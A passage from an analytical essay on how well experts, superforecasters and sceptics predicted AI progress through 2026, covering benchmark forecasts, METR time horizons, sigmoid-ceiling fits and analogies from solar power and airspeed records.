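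A forecast of no change would have been terrible on the AI questions, because it implies that no system would win IMO gold and that scores on the other three tests would stay at their 2022 levels. The pooled result therefore supports no change as a default for rare events and quantities that change slowly, but it provides almost no evidence about benchmark scores that were already rising quickly. The trend algorithm also did well, and was harder to beat than the no-change forecast. Taking the median of the forecasters' answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

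The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so the fact that some people were right about MATH is no reason to trust their forecasts about extinction more. A medium-term question is still open. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

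### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the same institute began monthly surveys of a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. When the surveys began, reasoning models were already on sale, and the earlier failures to foresee progress were well known.

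In the first report, the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The rise took little more than a year, while the experts had allowed about five.

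On 12 June 2026 the benchmark's owner corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. A score of 94% may not have been possible on the old version. If the errors had remained, the experts' forecasts might have looked more accurate, but for a reason unrelated to what AI could do.

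AI reached the panel's forecast for programming even sooner. In late 2025 the institute asked experts to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That was five of only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes the jump in underlying ability smaller than it looks. The forecast was still too low, since it allowed five years to reach 33%, and Todd puts the best result at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

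The panel's answers about time horizons show most clearly how fast it expected AI to progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest such horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, gives these figures and adds that the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030.

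Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December requires doubling about every 216 days. METR's slowest estimate, for the 50% horizon of models since 2019, was 196 days. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 requires doubling only about every three years. The experts therefore expected progress to be slightly slower than the long-run trend through the end of 2026, and much slower after that. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, reaching eight hours by 2028. The question did not require either group to assume a slowdown.

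The panel's wrong benchmark forecasts changed its broader expectations only a little. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how AI's effect on society in 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small changes may be reasonable, since AI can do well on a benchmark long before hospitals or factories change how they work. The median expert still didn't expect general AI, able to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, until 2050. That date assumes general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

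The forecasts of a separate panel on AI and biological weapons, which the institute reported on in 2025, went out of date faster. Most of its experts thought no model would match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests in 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 already did. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if such a model existed. Because o3 already met that condition, the lower figure no longer applied.

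### What the panelists were assuming

LEAP's panelists explain their forecasts, so readers can see how many assumed no new methods. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists who gave AI a low chance of solving a famous mathematics problem often argued that current language models fundamentally can't do such work, and several said it would take "entirely new architectures". On AI progress in general, one panelist wrote that anything beyond the slow scenario would need a "massive paradigm shift". Most panelists with high forecasts thought that steady improvement of existing models, with better tools, would be enough.

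On the mathematics question, the lowest tenth of experts gave AI a 10% chance or less of succeeding by 2040. Someone who answered 10% because present methods can't do the task was also assuming about a 90% chance that no sufficient method would appear within fifteen years.

Other panelists were cautious about scaling because they expected shortages of training data, expensive computing power and, above all, a lack of energy to limit progress. Others argued that large systems such as hospitals and governments take more than five years to change, whatever AI can do. Some distrusted the mood of 2025, which one of them called peak hype. A low forecast from the panel can reflect any of these views, so not every low forecast is evidence about what happens when people assume fixed methods.

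The fixed-method forecasts still failed. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four sources of progress would keep working: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer reasoning on each question, and software that lets models act as agents. He finds that all four did. If he is right, the panelists who expected little more from present methods underestimated them, whereas the forecasters of 2021 missed a method that was still to come.

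The first version of the report gave the average expert's "chance" of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%, and of a plateau near current levels (the "slow" scenario) as 28%. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. A critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), set out the exact wording. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 28% of colleagues to see it as slow, would have answered 28% for "slow" while giving that scenario no chance. The institute corrected its wording to describe the figures as predicted shares of the panel.

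The critic also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, with AI writing PhD-level literature reviews and handling about half of eight-hour freelance coding jobs. Both objections are reasons not to read the 28% as the experts' probability that AI will stall.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, so its results can be compared over a longer period. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI conferences, keeps the invitation vague about the topic and pays people to answer. The group also cautions that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to consider them highly reliable.

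The first survey, in which 352 researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, looked impressive for some years. Alexander graded the list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that, by early 2023, the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 survey used the same wording and did much worse. All nine milestones that had happened came sooner than the new respondents expected, eight of them outside their 90% intervals. Some had happened before the survey began. ChatGPT met five of the nine at about the same time, three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected each to take between four and ten years.

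Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, whatever year it is. If AI reaches the milestone in 2023, people who said "about six years" in 2016 were nearly right, and people who said it in 2022 were off by about five years. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved back by three years, half as much as it would have if respondents had always given the same number. A forecaster who always gives the same number keeps postponing the change, which is different from assuming that AI stands still, but readers who see only the latest survey can't tell which of the two is happening.

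In mathematics, by contrast, the researchers' forecast moved earlier. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal by 2066, and in 2022 they expected it by 2037. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found a median forecast of 2047 for human-level AI, thirteen years earlier than in the survey a year before.

Even after these revisions, forecasts for famous problems were still very cautious. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

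LEAP's experts were less cautious on a similar question in August and September 2025. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave lower forecasts pointed out that one Millennium problem had been solved in 25 years. They also argued that success on contest problems, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, is poor evidence that AI can solve problems on which mathematicians have spent whole careers.

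In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-open claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and bet that progress was not about to level off. By that judgement, AI reached the theorem milestone about four years after the 2022 survey. Respondents had expected it to take fifteen, so the pace ratio was nearly 4. In July several AI systems earned perfect scores at the IMO.

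On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such progress.

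On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

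| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016: theorem fit for a top journal | 2066 | May 2026 | about 5 |
| AI Impacts 2022: theorem fit for a top journal | 2037 | May 2026 | about 4 |
| AI Impacts 2024: famous open problem | about 2054 | September 2026 | about 17 |

The most recent forecast has the worst ratio, partly because the respondents had the hardest milestone to date and partly because any long forecast looks extreme when the event comes almost immediately. The error is still remarkable, because reasoning models already existed when these researchers answered and the result came 21 months later.

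The LEAP question will be harder to score, because its answer depends on the Clay institute's rules as well as on mathematics. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution counts only once it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so no solution published after 2025 can count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave a 2% chance of a "yes" by that date, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The one problem solved so far was recognized about seven years after the solution was published, so even the 2030 question could resolve as "no".

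A forecaster who was sure that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, and gave 90% for 2027 without reading the rules, will get a Brier score of 0.81. Mayland will get a much better score of 0.0004. Low forecasts for 2027 will score well because of the two-year wait in the rules, so their scores won't show that caution about AI was right. The 2040 forecast is better evidence because a two-year wait hardly matters over fifteen years. The median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not have solved one by 2040.

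### Cotra and Todd grade themselves

Ajeya Cotra and Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, both expected faster progress than most of the people above, but their published forecasts were still too low. Their errors are useful because both explained how they arrived at their forecasts.

Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, but she abandoned it within weeks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she relied more on the results for individual tasks. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person over eight hours. It seemed implausible to her that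 AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

One cause was Cotra's compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. She also came to think that long tasks may be easier than their length suggests, because a team can split a month-long project into pieces but can't usefully split the fixing of one small bug. An AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since people on a large project rely on a shared sense of the whole. But if it works even partly, extending the old trend will give a time horizon that is too short.

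In January she had also made ten forecasts about specific feats, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by then. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August, which she worked out with the help of two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest IMO problem, and it could probably make a simple story game. Her forecast that AI would produce a theorem worthy of a top journal had come true "in spirit", though some people doubted that AI could write the paper itself. Counting those last two, four of the ten had happened with more than four months of the year left.

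But progress was uneven. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while video and logistics were roughly in line with them. No AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, and she couldn't establish whether one had managed a child's birthday party. Overall, she estimates that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She adds that she chose feats partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the figure probably overstates the pace on messier work.

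Todd graded his forecasts in October 2026. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, a score that AI passed a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average panelist's forecast but less than half the score he reports AI had reached by the end of 2025. His prediction of a six-hour horizon at 80% success looked on track. His forecast that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 was the only one that might prove too high. He and most other forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by then. Three of the outcomes fell, or seemed likely to fall, within his ranges, and in both clear misses he had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

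He traces the misses to two habits. Like Cotra, he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast values halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. If progress raised one score from 2% to 4%, he would expect the same progress to raise another from 10% to 12%, when it would raise that score to about 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster could make either error without being cautious in general. The AI Digest respondents, who mostly expected rapid progress, came close on most of the 2025 benchmarks that Epoch AI scored.

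Correcting for trends would not have fixed Todd's forecast on the Millennium problems, which was a 7% chance by December 2027. He now calls it "woefully off", although the official answer for that date will probably be "no" because of the two-year rule. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new mathematical idea. Many of LEAP's low forecasters also believed in this gap, and had concluded that language models would never have such ideas.

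## Predictions that present methods will reach a ceiling

The belief that language models will never have new mathematical ideas is a ceiling forecast, because it sets a limit on what present methods can do. Prominent sceptics have made claims like this since 2022, some with dates. Readers can take most of these claims either as unconditional predictions or as forecasts that assume no new method, and the grade a claim gets often depends on which reading they use.

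### Sceptics' claims from 2022 to 2025

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that deep learning was perhaps "already approaching a point of diminishing returns" and recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. The prediction that progress would slow failed within four months, when Google's model raised the best MATH score to 50.3%, the result that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. The prediction that progress would slow without new methods is harder to judge, because Google's model was very large but also wrote out its steps, and Marcus hadn't said whether that would count as a new method.

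Marcus's claim about mathematics is easier to check. Later in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was converting "arbitrary proofs" from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. The claim has no final grade yet, but it looks much weaker since Claude delivered its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in such a form. Writing a new proof in Lean isn't the same task as translating someone else's, though it takes many of the same skills. Marcus could also still win because the bet covers "arbitrary" proofs, so a single published proof that AI couldn't convert might be enough.

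In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He thought that no text explains this. By the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a text model, could answer such questions. The claim fails on both readings, because the model met the condition of being trained only on text and the prediction was still wrong. LeCun could fairly reply that one right answer about a table doesn't show an understanding of physical objects, but then the example was a poor test of his view.

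In 2023 LeCun added a mathematical argument. Suppose that each word a model writes has a chance $e$ of sending the answer wrong, and that the model never recovers. An answer of $n$ words is then right with probability

$$(1-e)^n,$$

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. LeCun said that this was not fixable without a major redesign. But the same formula predicts rapid progress if $e$ falls. Success drops to one half at about $0.69/e$ steps, so an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps and a rate of 0.1% allows about 690. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues on this effect, in which ever smaller gains in accuracy per step produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. The assumption that a model never recovers has also become less realistic, since reasoning models often notice a mistake and try again. Whether reasoning training was the major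 redesign is a question of definition.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In June 2024, when GPT-4o solved about 5% of them, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. That December, o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. If the higher score counts, his prediction failed in six months. But Chollet had launched a prize for ARC on the grounds that progress needed new ideas, and he regarded o3 as a new idea because, he argued, nobody could have got its results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. If he was right, o3's scores are consistent with his forecast of what would happen without new ideas.

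In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery" after an age of scaling. These reports mostly concerned the claim that training larger models on more data was bringing smaller gains, which had some support. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, without reasoning training, and it solved only about 10% of the ARC puzzles. The benchmark results of 2025 show that many people were wrong to conclude from the reports that AI had stalled.

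The most detailed forecast of a ceiling is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in 2025 by Lunt, a programmer. It lists more than twenty predictions for the end of 2027, and the main reason he gives is that "LLMs will plateau". Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. He thinks LLMs have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly better at deep thinking.

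Lunt blames the design of the networks. GPT-3 passes information through 96 layers for each word, so it can take only 96 steps in a row before it produces that word. It then starts again from the text so far. He compares this to a person who writes down one word every ten seconds and forgets everything else in between. The comparison overstates the loss, because a transformer can also use the internal results it computed for earlier words. But the number of steps per word is still limited, and the usual way around this is to have the model write out its reasoning.

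Lunt predicted that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", but the mathematical results of 2026 have already contradicted this, more than a year before the deadline. He made an exception for a change of architecture, which he considered necessary for superintelligent AI. If the models behind those results are still transformers with reasoning training, he also set the ceiling for present methods too low, at least in mathematics. Some of his other predictions may well come true, such as that people will still speak of superintelligence as a future development.

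Other parts of Lunt's forecast are almost impossible to test. He expected AI to stay on task for much longer and to improve in reasoning and memory. In a footnote, he adds that LLMs had already begun to plateau in 2025 and that gains in reasoning and agency had hidden this. A longer time horizon therefore can't count against his forecast, and he gives no measurement of the underlying intelligence he thinks has stopped growing.

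### Why a new method leaves the forecast untested

The sceptics' best reply is that AI succeeded by adopting the methods they had said it needed. Marcus argued this in 2025 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Both models improve when they can write and run programs, which are symbolic tools of the kind he had recommended for years. AI's mathematical work in 2026 also fits this argument, since Lean checks proofs by explicit rules. Chollet can cite reasoning training, and the journalists of 2024 can point out that laboratories did change course.

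This reply is stronger for some sceptics than for others. Chollet called for new ideas, and developers found one. Lunt and LeCun thought the basic design of LLMs would have to be replaced, but reasoning training and tools were quickly added to that design instead. A sceptic who says "this will take something more" may be right and still mislead readers about when it will happen.

Even where the reply is fair, it doesn't show that the conditional forecast was right. Suppose that $q$ is the chance of a new method, $a$ is the chance of passing some test without one, and $b$ is the chance of passing with one. A new method arrives and a system passes. The probability of that combination was

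$$q \times b,$$

and $a$ isn't in it. With $q = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, the probability is 0.3 whether the forecaster thought the old methods had a 5% chance or a 95% chance. The result therefore gives no evidence about which of those two views was correct. A sceptic can't claim it as a success, and an optimist can't use it to show that the old methods would have been enough.

Some evidence about $a$ comes from systems that lack the new method, such as GPT-4.5. Its low ARC score suggests that scaling without reasoning training wouldn't have solved the puzzles soon, which favours Chollet. But such comparisons become less informative over time. Once reasoning training worked, laboratories moved money and talented staff to it, so later models without it don't show what the old approach would have achieved if nothing better had come along.

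### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

The sceptics above argued mostly from how LLMs work. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, argued from data instead. They took the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

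Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, $d$ is the release date, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential at first. It is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and then it slows. In the best fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

The paper's figures imply a rough upper limit on the ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed through that value, its ceiling would be less than twice that, or below 4 hours 34 minutes. The reported error is small enough that the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any single model, so the ceiling is no higher than about 5 hours 15 minutes.

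A second model tries to explain the shape. Ge and colleagues treat ability as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot h_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot h_{\text{reasoning}})$$

The reasoning term is zero for a model without reasoning training. The formula uses multiplication because better reasoning helps more in a better base model. In the main version, each technology follows its own sigmoid over time. The fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024, the same month as the reports that scaling had stalled, and the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base models slowed, and their combined growth looked like one steady exponential.

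Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case, the product of $k$ technologies whose sigmoids have the same steepness and evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and last midpoints it keeps growing, but its growth rate falls by the same amount each time a technology passes its midpoint. After the last midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can't grow more than fourfold.

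Growth from a series of technologies that each level off can look exponential until the last one matures. This doesn't show that AI is near its last technology, because the number of technologies, $k$, is an assumption. If someone invents another, $k$ rises and growth continues. The simplified case also predicts that growth slows as technologies mature, but METR's measured doubling time has become shorter. The fitted model can allow for that because its two sigmoids may differ in steepness.

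Ge and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two technologies is an assumption that needs testing and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. They evaluated every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and their two-part model has six parameters for 15 data points, while METR's exponential has two. They also say that comparing their curves' errors with METR's is unfair because the methods minimise different things. Their aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

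### What later models scored

The first test of the ceiling came in December 2025, before the paper appeared, when METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra gives the model's horizon as about five hours, which is close to the highest ceiling the sigmoid allows, but Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon led Cotra to abandon her forecast.

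Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted a levelling-off too soon. The result looks bad for the sigmoid, though the wide interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, almost exactly the sigmoid's highest possible ceiling. The task set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so very few can distinguish the best models. A later note by METR tries other reasonable analyses.

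| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different curve to success and task length | as low as about 8 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | about 8 hours (anywhere from 5 to 12) |

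The second row looks odd because counting Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by falling more gently, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Without the failures the curve is steeper, so it predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on long ones.

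The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose five machine-learning problems are public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. The noise correction is the least certain. METR finds that four out of five human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that the longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than they appear.

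Most of these changes lower the estimate, but ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Of the individual corrections, only the extreme end of the noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's estimate to the sigmoid's ceiling. Several corrections combined could also lower it that far, but they overlap, and METR reports that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within the original interval.

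Measurements since then have passed the ceiling. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which discusses the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, roughly eight times the sigmoid's highest possible ceiling. The ratio is rough because the update uses new, longer tasks, but no plausible change of tasks would account for the whole gap.

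The two-part model lasted longer. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and Ge and colleagues expected growth to level off only after that. Once both sigmoids are past their midpoints, each technology can at most double, so their product can grow at most fourfold from its level in June 2026. At METR's older rate, a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have reached roughly six hours by then. The model's ceiling is therefore at most about 25 hours, and probably much lower, since base models had passed their midpoint eighteen months earlier. A 40-hour horizon exceeds this ceiling too.

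The unconditional prediction of an early plateau has failed on METR's tasks. It is less clear whether the conditional forecast, that ability will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, has failed too. If reasoning training alone produced the gains of 2026, it has. If laboratories found another method of that size and kept it private, the forecast remains untested because its condition didn't hold. Ge and colleagues didn't say how anyone outside the laboratories could tell which of these happened.

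A ceiling could still exist on other kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. Training by trial and reward needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, which such tasks lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. By converting general benchmark scores into METR's units, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

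Naam's comparison is a serious objection to treating METR's horizons as a measure of everyday work. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Anyone now defending a ceiling forecast would do better to make it about everyday work, with a number and a date.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

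Ge and colleagues might have been unlucky with their choice of curve, but no choice would have given them a reliable ceiling. A sigmoid with ceiling $L$, growth rate $r$ and midpoint $m$ is

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}.$$

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is nearly the same as

$$h(t) \approx L e^{-rm} \cdot e^{rt}.$$

The ceiling $L$ and the midpoint $m$ appear only in the product $Le^{-rm}$. Doubling $L$ and moving $m$ later by the doubling time, $\ln 2 / r$, leaves that product unchanged, so a ceiling twice as high means the bend comes one doubling later.

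In the invented example below, all three curves initially double about every seven months. The first has a ceiling of 40 hours and a midpoint at month 28, the second has a ceiling of 80 hours and a midpoint at month 35, and the third has no ceiling.

| Month | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 80 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 14 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 10 |
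| 21 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 28 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40 |
| 42 | 32.0 | 53.3 | 160 |

METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, but at month 14 the lowest and highest curves differ by only 25%. They don't differ by a factor of two until month 28, when the first curve is already halfway to its ceiling. Combining results from many models narrows the uncertainty, but the models are all tested on the same tasks, so errors in those tasks don't average out.

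METR says it doesn't fit a sigmoid because small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is visible. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* confirms the problem with real data. It fits four curves for the growth of ability, and all four match METR's results about equally well. One is a steady exponential, two allow faster growth, and the fourth levels off. The exponential reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, the fastest-growing curve reaches it in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches it.

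A METR researcher replied in the comments that results going back to 2019 should favour the exponential or something slightly faster. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. This supports Ge and colleagues' point about fragile forecasts. It also means that their own inflection point was fragile, because a ceiling can't be reliably located from data that fit all four shapes about equally well.

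Ge and colleagues dated the inflection point to June 2025, while METR had fitted the same kind of curve and found one far in the future. Much of the difference probably comes from the scale on which each measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. Suppose that a curve gives an early model a horizon of 12 minutes when its true horizon is 6, and gives GPT-5 a horizon that is 10% (13.7 minutes) too long. In minutes, the squared errors are 36 and about 188, so the error on GPT-5 counts five times as much. In natural logarithms, they are 0.48 and 0.009, so the error on the early model counts more than fifty times as much.

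A fit in plain minutes therefore gives almost no weight to the years in which horizons went from seconds to minutes, which are most of the evidence for exponential growth. The last few models determine where the curve bends, and if one or two of them come in slightly below the trend, the best fit is a curve that is already slowing down. Minutes would be the right scale for someone who cares only about errors in hours of work. But METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon, so an error of 20 minutes matters much less for a two-hour horizon than for a five-minute one, and a logarithmic scale accounts for this.

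A trend can also bend because of the unit it is measured in. By Fithian's estimates, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so steadily improving models will pass through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. A period of slow growth can mislead people too. A commenter on Lunt's post noted that time horizons had doubled only once in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before a faster trend began in June 2024. The same commenter thought the faster trend had probably ended with o3 in 2025, but it continued after o3.

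### Solar power and airspeed

Forecasters have made the same mistake outside AI. Astral Codex Ten reproduces A. E. Hoekstra's chart of solar power predictions from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency predicted that annual installations would level off near their latest value, but they kept growing. The United Nations has made similar errors for countries with falling birth rates, predicting in each new edition of its projections that the decline was about to ease.

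The solar predictions were conservative in nearly the same way as the AI forecasts considered here. The agency's main scenarios assume only the policies that governments have already adopted or announced, and the agency doesn't present these scenarios as predictions. Strictly, they are conditional forecasts, and their condition failed whenever a government introduced new support. Planners who used them as plain predictions still expected far too little solar power. One wrong prediction that growth would level off could be bad luck, but a forecaster who postpones the levelling-off every year and keeps the same method has a bias that the next forecast will probably share.

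Airspeed records are the best counterexample. They rose for decades as propellers gave way to turbojets and then to engines that worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress air. Each type of engine improved until it neared its physical limit. A prediction that propeller aircraft would reach a ceiling was therefore correct, but aircraft with jet engines went on to fly faster. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, set it. Faster flight was physically possible, but no government or company wanted to pay for the next type of engine.

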